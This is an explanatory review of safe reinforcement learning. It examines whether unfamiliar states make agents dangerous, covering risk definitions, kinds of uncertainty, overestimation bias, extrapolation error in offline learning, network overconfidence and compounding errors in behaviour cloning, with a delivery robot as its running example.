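# Unfamiliar States and Danger in Reinforcement Learning: How Not Knowing What to Do Leads to Harm, and When It Does Not

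## Unfamiliar states, dangerous states and the claim that links them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state, meaning the parts of its situation that affect what happens next, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent isn't told which action was correct, so it has to learn this from the rewards. Many actions bring their benefit late, since an action that earns nothing now can lead to a state from which large rewards follow.

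Take a delivery robot that carries parcels around an office building. Its state consists of its position, speed, battery charge and load, together with whatever its sensors register nearby. It can drive, turn, stop or call a lift. It earns a reward for each parcel it delivers and loses a little for every minute it spends. The rule by which it picks an action in each state is its policy, usually written π. The rewards it collects from some moment onwards add up to the return, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less. The value function gives, for each state x, the return that the robot can expect if it starts in x and follows its policy:

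V(x, π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | x₀ = x]

Suppose the robot learned in one building for three months and its owner then moves it to another. Much of the new building resembles the old one, but some features, such as a ramp, a glass wall or an open staircase, are new to the robot. Its policy and value function still reflect the old building, and when it stands in front of the glass wall it is in an unfamiliar state, one unlike those it has learned from. The robot can also reach unfamiliar states in the old building. While it is still learning, it has to explore, which means trying actions other than the best one it has found so far, and exploring can take it into a part of the building where it has never been.

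### Error states and risk

Asking whether unfamiliar states are dangerous makes sense only if "dangerous" is defined without reference to familiarity. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) gave such a definition in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, first published in 2005. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes some threshold. The return corresponds to the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the return when human lives are at stake. A large negative reward for explosions would teach the agent to avoid them in general, but the operator would still not know how likely an explosion was.

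So they kept the two apart. They marked out a set Φ of error states, which are undesirable or dangerous to enter and which end the agent's control. A second set, Γ, holds the states in which an episode ends without error. The risk of a state x under a policy π is then the probability that the sequence of states starting at x ends in an error state:

ρ(x, π) = P(some xᵢ lies in Φ | x₀ = x)

An error state has risk 1, a state in Γ has risk 0, and the risk of any other state depends on the policy. García and Fernández (2014) adopted this definition in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, first published in 2012, and described the harm as control ending with damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or anything outside it.

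To illustrate the definition, suppose the robot's policy takes it from a certain corridor to the lobby with probability 0.98 and to the head of a staircase with probability 0.02. Nothing goes wrong from the lobby. At the staircase, the robot drives on half the time and falls whenever it does. The risk of the corridor is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 in 100. If an engineer changes one rule so that the robot always stops and turns back at the staircase, the risk of the corridor drops to zero, although the building hasn't changed. Risk in this sense therefore depends on both the state and the policy. Outside the error states, no place in the building is dangerous under every policy, so ignorance can make a state dangerous only through the actions the policy selects there.

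Geibel and Wysotzki also showed that an agent can learn risk much as it learns value. The agent receives a second signal that totals 1 over an episode ending in an error state and 0 over any other episode. The expected undiscounted total of this signal equals the risk. The user then sets a threshold ω and looks for the highest-value policy whose risk stays below it.

Most earlier work on reinforcement learning instead defined risk as the variance of the return or its worst case. But a policy can have low variance and still be dangerous, as when a robot drives down the stairs every time. In a simple grid world, Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goal as fast as possible.

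### Uncertainty from ignorance and uncertainty from chance

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of "not knowing". Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world and remains however much the agent learns. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) gives the example of a coin with unknown bias. Each flip improves the estimate of the bias, but the next flip is still just as random. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), the example is an agent that plays arcade games. Its epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing in advance how the particular game works. If the game turns out to be Tetris, the uncertainty about the random shape of the next piece is aleatoric.

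The robot in its new building has epistemic uncertainty about whether the lift stops at the basement, and one ride removes it. Exactly when somebody will step out of a doorway is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even in a corridor the robot has driven a thousand times. Unfamiliar states are, roughly, states of high epistemic uncertainty, but danger can come from either kind.

The distinction between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest, because what counts as chance depends partly on what the agent senses. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a model that predicts how far cars travel on a highway in a given time. Without data on the cars' speed, the variation in distance looks like chance, and data on more cars will not explain it. If the data include speed, the model can learn to explain the variation.

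*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) raises a newer objection to the word "reduce". It proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric and yet remains after any amount of the kind of data the system meets in use, although a single observation obtained another way would remove it. The robot could drive its usual corridors for a year without learning whether the floor of a storeroom it never enters would bear its weight, but the building plans would show this immediately. Epistemic uncertainty is thus uncertainty that the right data could reduce, and more of the same experience may not provide that data.

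### The claim

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) contains the sentence that most directly links unfamiliarity to danger. The sentence appears in a discussion of a common way to make learning safer, in which the agent starts from a teacher's demonstrations or an engineer's existing controller instead of from random behaviour. One team that won a helicopter-hovering competition in 2009 seeded its learning algorithm with several teachers' policies, which indirectly limited the damage to the helicopter.

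García and Fernández saw two main problems with the method. The head start may leave out important states, in which case the agent settles on a mediocre policy. More relevant here, the agent keeps exploring after the initial training phase and can reach new states for which it has no information on how to act. As a result, they wrote, "the probability of incurring damage or injury is greatly increased".

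The passage attributes the danger to missing information, and a new state matters because the agent lacks information about what to do there. The comparison is presumably with states covered by the teacher's examples, where the agent can copy an action that has been tried. The passage gives no measurement of the increase, so "greatly" is supported only by the reasoning and by the reader's sense of what happens when an untrained person takes over a helicopter.

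The claim is also narrow in scope. García and Fernández were writing about agents that explore after an initial training phase, and such agents deliberately depart from their best-known action. A robot that has finished learning also meets new states when it arrives in a new building, but it no longer explores, and the states are new because its surroundings changed. Extending the claim to that robot is natural but needs separate support.

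The literature contains two versions of the claim that links unfamiliarity to risk. The survey's sentence expresses the weaker version, that unfamiliarity raises risk. The stronger version equates the two, and García and Fernández had already built it into their earlier algorithm, which assigns maximum risk to any state too far from the ones in its memory.

### Three things an agent may not know

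"No information on how to act" sounds like a single condition. An agent can lack at least three things, and the robot can lack each of them while having the other two. (To say that the robot "knows" something means only that its stored data and learned functions yield the correct answer.)

*The state may be unlike past ones.* The robot turns into a corridor with orange walls and a patterned floor, unlike anything its cameras have recorded. Its wheels grip as usual, its map is right and the parcel is for the room at the far end, so driving forward still moves it forward and is the correct action.

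*The outcome of an action may be unknown.* Every morning the robot calls the lift in a lobby it has visited hundreds of times, and it cannot tell whether the lift will take five seconds or two minutes. The state is familiar, and calling the lift is the right action. The robot's ignorance of the waiting time is aleatoric. Ignorance of an outcome can also be epistemic, as with a button in the same lobby that the robot has never pressed and has no need to press.

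*The right action may be unknown.* The robot stands at its usual depot with twelve parcels. It knows every corridor and can predict where each turn will take it, but it has not worked out the best delivery order. Chess players are usually in this position. They know exactly what board each legal move will produce but not which move is best.

These conditions often occur together, so they are easy to treat as one. In García and Fernández's algorithm, they coincide by design, because the agent acts by looking up the nearest remembered state, and a state too far from every remembered state retrieves no action. Other researchers measure ignorance about outcomes instead. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines a confidence function that rates how well the agent's model of the world matches the real transitions and rewards for a given state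 and action. The function is 0 where the agent has no knowledge and approaches 1 as its confidence grows.

The third kind of ignorance is hard to measure, as an early attempt showed. Clouse, whose 1997 work García and Fernández describe in their survey, let an agent ask a teacher for help when it was unsure which action to choose. He treated the agent as unsure when the Q-values of all available actions were close together. A Q-value is the return the agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. The test gave odd results in mazes, where the cells are so well connected that the true Q-values lie close together anyway. A small spread there does not show that the agent lacks knowledge.

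Clouse's agent had some signal to act on, which raises a further distinction between recognised and unrecognised ignorance. An agent with recognised ignorance detects that it does not know what to do and can respond. In front of the glass wall, such a robot might stop, back away or call an operator. A robot that knows just as little about the wall but does not detect its ignorance takes the wall for open space and keeps its speed. Agents may fail to recognise their ignorance. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that machine-learning models can make confident but wrong predictions in situations that their training data did not include.

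### Familiar or unfamiliar, safe or dangerous

Because risk is defined independently of experience, familiar and unfamiliar states can each be dangerous or safe, which gives four combinations. A state is "dangerous" here if the robot's risk in it is high under its current policy.

| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | The corridor outside the depot, which the robot drives forty times a day | The loading bay it crosses every morning, where forklifts reverse without warning |
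| **Unfamiliar** | An empty, carpeted meeting room in the new building | The head of an open staircase, which its sensors register as more corridor |

The loading bay is dangerous because the forklifts move unpredictably, and spending more mornings there will not help the robot predict them. The meeting room is as new to the robot as the staircase, but the robot can drive anywhere in it without hurting itself or anyone else.

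On the weaker reading of the claim, a larger share of unfamiliar states than of familiar ones is dangerous. This can be true even if many unfamiliar states are harmless, like the meeting rooms, and many familiar ones are dangerous, like the loading bays. The stronger reading, if it is to match risk in Geibel and Wysotzki's sense, allows no exceptions of either kind, so a single harmless new room refutes it.

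Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, who examined 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2022, treat unfamiliarity and danger as separate properties. They define an exploration risk as a set of transitions that are all both unexplored, meaning the agent's confidence is below a threshold, and undesirable, meaning the reward is below another threshold. The meeting room meets only the first condition, so it is not an exploration risk. They add that exploration risks are the only risks that change as the agent learns, because enough knowledge can remove them. A hole in the floor of an otherwise predictable building is an exploration risk, since a robot with enough experience can drive around it.

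Car makers work with a similar grid. ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise although nothing in the vehicle is broken. A sensor may fail to perceive the surroundings correctly, or a decision-making algorithm may behave unexpectedly. ISO notes that these factors are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning. The standard has a clause on "the four scenario areas". *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of the testing literature, explains that these areas classify driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. In ISO's earlier draft of the standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), known hazardous scenarios form Area 2 and unknown hazardous ones Area 3, and each area has its own chapter on evaluation.

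The two areas require different evidence. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers have to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk of unknown ones is low enough. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. ISO defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a large set of unknown scenarios that rarely occur, or that cause only minor damage, may matter less than one known scenario at a crossing. Geibel and Wysotzki's probability does not include severity, so it counts every error state equally.

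ISO calls a scenario hazardous when it causes hazardous behaviour by the vehicle, so the hazard depends on what the vehicle does, much as risk depends on the policy. The distinction between known and unknown scenarios corresponds less closely to what is familiar or unfamiliar to an agent. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes this distinction in terms of the prior knowledge one may have that a scenario will occur in operation, and the engineers have that knowledge. They may have listed and planned for a scenario that never appeared in the data from which the driving software learned. That scenario is known in ISO's sense but unfamiliar to the software.

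## What a trained agent does in a state it has not seen

Unlike García and Fernández's lookup agent, most current agents produce an action however strange the state, because they use a neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes until the outputs fit the data. The function accepts any input of the right size. Camera images of a glass wall and an ordinary corridor are both grids of numbers, and the delivery robot's network turns either grid into an output by the same multiplications and additions. It has no separate result for images unlike those it trained on.

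How the output becomes an action depends on the kind of agent. A policy network returns a probability for each action, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the agent always draws some action. An agent built on a language model draws the next piece of text in the same way. A value-based agent's network returns a Q-value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest. A planning agent predicts where sequences of actions would lead and takes the first step of the sequence that scores best. Stopping or calling for help may be among the available actions, but the agent does either only if the same process selects it.

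Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, distinguish predictions based on evidence, where the network trained on that input, from predictions based on generalisation from other inputs. A Q-value of 7 looks the same in both cases. Generalisation is often right, as when the robot drives straight through the corridor with orange walls, but nothing checks it. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, start from the premise that learned policies and values are unreliable where the agent has little data, so exploratory actions there may be unsafe or irreversible. They assert this in their introduction and do not measure it. Unreliable outputs could also err on the safe side, so the premise needs an explanation of which errors the agent acts on.

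### Why the best-looking action is often overrated

For value-based agents, part of the account is simple arithmetic. Suppose the robot takes action a in state x, receives reward r and arrives in state x′. Q-learning, the standard method for learning Q-values, then moves the estimate Q(x, a) towards a target:

Y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′)

The second term represents the best the robot can do from x′ onwards. This quantity is unknown, so the formula uses the network's estimates, including those for actions the robot has never tried in x′. If the estimates contain errors, the action with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value the network has overestimated.

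Suppose ten actions are each truly worth 0, and the network's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is too high unless all ten errors are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. On average, the best-looking action appears to be worth about 1.54. With two actions this average would be 0.56, and with one it would be 0.

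*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, Google DeepMind, 2015) uses the same set-up and shows that the bias typically grows with the number of actions. It also proves that the bias does not require the errors to be normal or independent. If m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero but have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), which is a third of a point for ten actions and C = 1. The excess then spreads to earlier states, because an inflated value for x′ raises the target for x, and later the target for the state before x.

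Nothing in this example harms the robot, because all ten actions are equally good. The same mechanism can do harm when the untried actions are worse than a familiar one. Suppose the robot has often tried stopping and correctly values it at 0, while ten untried actions are each worth −1 and their estimated values have errors with a standard deviation of 2. Each untried action has a 31% chance of looking better than stopping. The chance that at least one does is 97.5%, and the robot takes whichever action looks best. The estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but the robot acts on the ones that are too high. This result assumes that errors are larger for untried actions and largely independent, since the robot would stop if the network underrated all ten.

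Van Hasselt and his co-authors reduced the bias by choosing the action with one set of estimates and taking its value from another. If the two sets were independent, the chosen action in the ten-action example would appear to be worth 0 on average. This corrects the value used in the target, although the agent still chooses the action that the first set overestimates most. Their practical version, Double DQN, takes the second set from an older copy of the same network. The two sets therefore share errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy.

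The overestimates also appeared outside toy examples. DQN, a well-known agent that combines Q-learning with a deep network, overestimated its future reward in all 49 Atari games on which van Hasselt and colleagues tested it, by varying amounts. In two of the games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as the estimates began to rise. The median score across all the games was 93.5% for DQN and 114.7% for Double DQN, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. But overestimation isn't always harmful. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its future reward, and an error that raises all values equally doesn't change the ranking of actions.

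Planning can suffer from the same problem. A search through a learned model finds the plan that is best in the model, and Oren and colleagues note that where the model is inaccurate, this can lead to arbitrarily bad actions in the real environment. A search that compares thousands of plans picks the one with the highest estimate, so comparing more plans plausibly makes it more likely to choose one whose value is overestimated. The problem remains even with a perfect model of the environment if the agent scores the end of each plan with a learned value function, because that function can also be wrong in states missing from its training.

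### Actions missing from the data

An agent that explores can discover that it has overrated an action by trying it. In offline, or batch, reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record and cannot test its estimates this way. This approach is attractive where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, and it shows most clearly what happens when errors about unfamiliar states and actions go uncorrected.

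Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, used the term extrapolation error for unrealistic value estimates of state-action pairs that the data do not contain. Their main experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a method in which one network estimates Q-values and another learns to output the action that the first rates highest. Since Hopper's actions vary continuously, no record can include them all. An offline DDPG agent learned from three kinds of record:

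- a varied record of a million steps, collected by another DDPG agent with a lot of random noise added to its actions
- the growing record of a second DDPG agent that was learning at the same time, with both agents training on identical data and only the second one choosing actions
- a million steps by an agent that had already mastered the task

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had gathered the data. The second case is the most informative, because the gap appeared in every trial even though the two agents used the same algorithm on the same data. When trained on the expert's record, the offline agent soon learned to prefer actions the expert had not taken. Its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task, even though its data consisted of good examples.

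Fujimoto and colleagues explain the difference by noting that an agent in control tries the action it overrates, gathers data on it and corrects the estimate. They add that the overestimates may even lead to useful exploration. But this way of correcting errors can be dangerous, because it draws the agent towards actions it knows little about. If one of them sends the robot down the stairs, the agent corrects its estimate only by falling. This provides a mechanism for García and Fernández's claim that danger rises when an exploring agent enters new states. The Hopper experiments do not measure that danger, however. They measure returns, which can be low without any damage, and many of the errors concern untried actions in familiar states rather than new ones.

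The proposed solution, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), keeps the agent's actions close to those in the record. A generative model trained on the record proposes actions like those taken in similar states, another network adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ was the only method tested that matched or beat the agent that produced the data in every task, although copying the expert worked best on the expert's record. A follow-up, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), tested a version of BCQ on Atari games. It again outperformed the other offline methods, which did worse than both an ordinary DQN and the policy that had gathered the data.

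Offline methods now routinely guard against this error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists BCQ and four later algorithms (BEAR, CQL, TD3+BC and IQL) as major ways to control unfamiliar actions. Some keep the policy near the recorded actions, while others are pessimistic, meaning they push value estimates below the true values so that untried actions don't look attractive. If a method subtracted 4 from the estimate of each untried action in the example with stopping, the chance that one of them beats stopping would fall from 97.5% to about 6%.

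Pessimism also rules out untried actions that are good. Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* that existing constraints are often too conservative, which leads to poor value estimates and limits improvement. Their method adjusts the value of an unfamiliar action towards the values of similar actions in the data, but only within a limited neighbourhood of the data.

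Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the pattern of pessimism may matter more than the amount when an agent meets new surroundings. They trained networks to control a two-jointed arm whose shoulder sat at one of four points on a circle, 90 degrees apart, and whose hand had to reach the centre. Then they tested the arm at other angles. When the training values were equally pessimistic at all four points, performance at the new angles stayed close to optimal, even with pessimism ten times as large as the highest possible return. When the pattern of pessimism broke the symmetry of the task, the arm never did better, and it did worse as pessimism grew. Their proofs assume infinitely wide networks and an exact symmetry. Still, the arm is a small example of a trained agent doing the right thing in an unfamiliar state because its network had learned a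 regularity that carries over.

### Confidence far from the data

Evidence from image classifiers counts against relying on the spread of an agent's action probabilities as a warning that a state is unfamiliar. The warning would work if the agent spread probability over several actions in such states. An image classifier is a network that gives each of several classes a probability and assigns a picture to one of them. The highest probability counts as the network's confidence.

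Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence can approach 100% far from anything in the training set. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLUs, common units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function within each. As all the numbers in almost any input are multiplied by a growing factor, the input eventually stays in a single region, where the score of each class changes along a straight line. If the slopes of these lines differ, the gaps between the scores grow without limit, and the probability of each class depends on those gaps. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 73%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives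 more than 99.99%.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) also shows that simple ReLU networks with very many weights, trained in the usual way, approach linear functions along any direction from the origin. This suggests that, far enough from the origin, a value-based agent's Q-value for one action exceeds the others by any given margin, whether or not that action is good.

Hein and colleagues also measured networks' average confidence on pictures that belonged to none of the classes they had learned. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs in ten or a hundred classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

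| Trained on | Lowest possible confidence | Own test images | Other image sets | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 99.1% | 49.2–82.1% | 46.3% |
| SVHN | 10% | 98.0% | 72.2–73.2% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 94.9% | 73.8–80.0% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 75.1% | 53.1–59.2% | 61.4% |

Confidence fell on the unfamiliar images in every case but stayed far above chance. Further training that penalized confidence on noise lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence to 10% on random noise, but it remained at 76.4% on photographs from CIFAR-100, which look more like the network's training images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes a different fix, which adds an extra class that provably dominates the others far from the training data.

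A policy network with the same structure can put nearly all its probability on one action in a state far from its training data, so acting decisively is not evidence that the agent has met anything similar before. But the theorem has limited implications for agents because it requires inputs that can grow without bound. Hein and colleagues point out that pixel values are bounded. Most unfamiliar states combine ordinary readings in new ways rather than containing extremely large ones.

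Confidence also means something different in a policy than in a classifier. A classifier of house numbers has no correct answer for a photograph of a dog, so any confident answer is a mistake. But the robot in a strange corridor nearly always has at least one good action, and it may be confident in that one. A policy's probabilities are also the rates at which the agent takes each action, which need not match the chance that the action is right. Overconfidence therefore removes a warning sign but, by itself, is weak evidence of how often the robot does harm.

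### Drift towards a constant

The falling confidence in the table fits a pattern that Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found more widely. As inputs moved away from the training data, their networks' outputs often approached a constant. It was usually close to the best answer a network could give without looking at the input at all, which they call the optimal constant solution:

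c* = the c that minimises (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ)

Here the yᵢ are the N correct answers in the training data and L measures the error. For a classifier, c* is the share of each class in the training data, and for a network trained with squared error to predict rewards, it is the average reward of each action.

They trained two types of network on eight datasets of images and text, with three ways of measuring error. They measured unfamiliarity by training a simple second model to distinguish the test data from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant that it could not distinguish them, and 1 meant that it separated them perfectly. Across the datasets, outputs were closer to the constant when scores were higher. This is apparently because unfamiliar inputs match the patterns stored in a network's weights poorly, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then comes mainly from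 the biases, which are fixed numbers that each layer adds whatever the input.

This is compatible with the theorem about ReLU networks because the two concern different inputs. The theorem applies to an input whose numbers grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly used blurred, noisy or differently drawn pictures whose numbers stay in the normal range. They also found exceptions. Images altered to mislead a digit classifier moved its outputs further from the constant. Adding speckled noise to faces did the same to a network that estimated people's ages, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles.

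Whether the drift is good for safety depends on the constant. Kang and colleagues tested this by having an agent either name the class of a picture or abstain. The agent earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, naming any given class is right one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. An agent that predicts the reward for each option and picks the highest should therefore abstain more often as pictures become less familiar, and it did. A standard classifier, trained only to name the right class, has no constant that favours abstaining. It almost never abstained, and its reward fell further behind the other agent's as the pictures became less familiar.

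The agent was cautious because its training data recorded the results of naming classes indiscriminately. If it had learned from its own competent behaviour instead, and 95% of the named classes in the data were correct, the average reward for naming one would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.75, and the same drift would make the agent guess. The break-even point is 80% correct. The experiment did not test this case, but it matters for agents in use, whose data often come from skilled operators or from a late stage of training.

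If the delivery robot's records contain many collisions from early in training, driving forward may have a lower average value than stopping, and the robot would tend to stop at the glass wall. If they contain three months of smooth deliveries, driving forward has the higher average, and the robot would tend to drive into the glass. A policy network trained to copy a human driver would tend towards whatever the human did most often. On an empty road that may be holding the wheel straight, which is harmless on a straight stretch but not on a bend.

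Kang and colleagues studied single decisions and left Q-learning and policy-gradient methods for later work. Q-learning's targets include the maximum of the network's own estimates, so the average that the network drifts towards could itself be too high.

### Policies tested on unfamiliar states

Direct tests of trained policies are a better guide than analogies with classifiers. In an early test on Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues also started games from positions that a human expert had reached, because each game normally begins in the same way and an agent could do well by memorising a sequence of moves. DQN's median score was 47.5% from these positions, against 93.5% from the normal start, and Double DQN's was 88.4% against 114.7%. The time limit may explain part of the drop, since games from the human positions lasted up to 30 minutes instead of 5. Even so, Double DQN's score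 fell much less than DQN's, so the effect of an unfamiliar start seems to depend heavily on how the agent learned.

*RAD* (2025) applies a similar test to offline agents. It trains them on a record of moderately good behaviour, then starts them in states taken from a record of random behaviour. A policy that retrieves good examples from the data and uses them as targets handled these starts better than the other methods tested. Because the agents start in unfamiliar states, the test separates how they respond to such states from the mistakes that would lead there in normal use.

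*One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025) compares the actions of trained agents with an expert's. Two offline methods learned to control a simulated running robot from mediocre data, then were tested in states the expert visits, most of which the training data lacked. The mean squared error between their actions and the expert's was 0.458 for the new method and 0.462 for an older one, or 0.560 and 0.582 with a second training set. The differences between the methods are small, and the figures cannot isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, since a policy trained on mediocre data would differ from an expert in familiar states too. Distance from the expert's action is also a poor measure of harm, because an agent can brake a little late in an empty corridor without consequence.

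The experiments in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) suggest that offline methods may already learn good policies for the states in their data. How well the policy's actions generalised to the states it reached in use often limited performance, and very few methods explicitly control what a policy does in new states. No method can guarantee good actions there without wider data or assumptions about how the new states resemble the old, since in the worst case the new states could be the ones in which the policy errs.

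All these tests measure performance rather than injury, and an agent can also score low because it competently pursues the wrong goal. The states an agent reaches in use depend on its earlier actions, so a single wrong action can also change which states come next.

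## How one wrong action becomes lasting harm

Most wrong actions do little harm by themselves. If the delivery robot steers slightly too far to the left, it ends up ten centimetres closer to the wall and can steer back. Lasting harm can follow when one mistake makes the next more likely, or when no later action can correct it.

### How small errors accumulate

It is easiest to analyse how errors accumulate in behaviour cloning, where an agent learns by copying an expert. The agent trains a policy on a record of the states the expert met, to predict the action the expert took in each. For example, an engineer might steer the delivery robot around the building for a week and then train a network on the record.

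Most prediction methods assume that the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this assumption fails for a clone, because its own actions influence the states it meets next. A small steering error takes the robot to a position that the engineer never drove through. The network has fewer relevant training examples there, so the next error is more likely and takes the robot further from the engineer's path.

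Ross and Bagnell showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. To derive the bound, suppose a task lasts T steps, with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step. Let εₜ be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's in the state the expert reaches at step t, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the T steps. The engineer can estimate ε from demonstrations kept out of the training data.

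1. Until its first error, the clone has taken the same actions as the expert, so it is in a state that the expert would also have reached. The chance that its first error comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ.
2. After that error, ε carries no information about what the clone does, because it describes only the expert's states. In the worst case, the clone pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which makes T − t + 1 steps.
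3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most the sum of εₜ(T − t + 1) over all steps. Since T − t + 1 is never more than T, this sum is at most T × Tε.

If J(π) is the expected total cost of the clone's policy and J(π\*) that of the expert's, the result is the bound that *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) gives:

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

If the clone instead returned to the expert's path immediately after each error, each error would affect at most one step and the extra loss would be about Tε.

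Suppose the robot follows a route of 100 steps and has a 1% chance at each step of permanently leaving familiar states, after which all its actions are wrong. The probability that it is still on the route after t steps is 0.99ᵗ, so the expected number of wrong steps is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ for t from 1 to 100, which is about 37. If the robot corrected each error at once, the expected number would be 100 × 0.01 = 1. The table also covers other route lengths and a robot that, once off the route, has a 10% chance per step of getting back.

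| Steps in the route | Wrong steps if it never gets back | With a 10% chance per step of getting back | If it corrects each error at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37 | 8 | 1 |
| 200 | 114 | 17 | 2 |

If the robot never gets back on the route, doubling the length from 10 to 20 steps nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps, as a quadratic law predicts. Growth slows on longer routes because the number of wrong steps cannot exceed the total number of steps. For 100 steps, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 wrong steps, the same as assuming that every step is wrong. Even a modest ability to get back on the route prevents most of the wrong steps.

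A lost robot may wander around harmlessly. But suppose that each wrong step has a 1% chance of ending in an error state. The robot is equally likely to make a first mistake whether or not it can recover, but its risk at the start of the 100-step route, in Geibel and Wysotzki's sense, is about 27% if it never gets back on the route and about 1% if it corrects each mistake at once.

Ross and Bagnell proposed two training methods that begin with the expert in control and gradually hand over to the learned policy. This lets the learner train on some of the states to which its own errors lead. Both methods did better than plain cloning on a 3D racing game and a version of *Mario Bros.*

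### When the quadratic bound is too pessimistic, and when it is too mild

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that an environment with only three states can reach this worst-case bound. However, they prove a better guarantee for a very common way of training clones, which penalises the network by log(1/p), where p is the probability the network gave to the expert's action.

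The proof counts errors by the episode instead of by the step. It assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, that the candidate policies include the expert's own, and that the same network weights are used at every step. Under these assumptions, the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in an episode has an upper limit that depends on the number of demonstrations and candidate policies, but not on the episode's length, T. A departure can lose at most the whole episode's reward, so the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

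This is consistent with the 37-step example, which assumes a 1% chance of leaving the route at each step, whatever the route's length. The newer guarantee caps the chance that a clone ever leaves the route, and the cap is the same for long and short routes given equally many complete demonstrations of each. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the share of the expert's reward that clones failed to earn did not rise with the length of the task. The guarantee limits how often a clone leaves the expert's path, but does not help it once it has left.

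The quadratic dependence remains if the policy has separate parameters for each step. It can also remain if the expert acts partly at random and reward accrues at every step, even when the learner can consult the expert during training.

Foster and colleagues also explain when consulting the expert helps. They use a recoverability parameter μ, the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over from the next step. If the robot drifts towards a wall, the loss is small because the expert can steer back. If it drives over the edge of a staircase, the expert can do nothing, and μ may be as large as the reward for the whole task. In the DAgger method, the learner acts and the expert marks the right action in each state the learner reaches. This guarantees a limit on the learner's loss proportional to μT, where T is the length of the task. The limit grows linearly with T when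 the expert can recover from any mistake with little loss, but quadratically again when μ is close to T.

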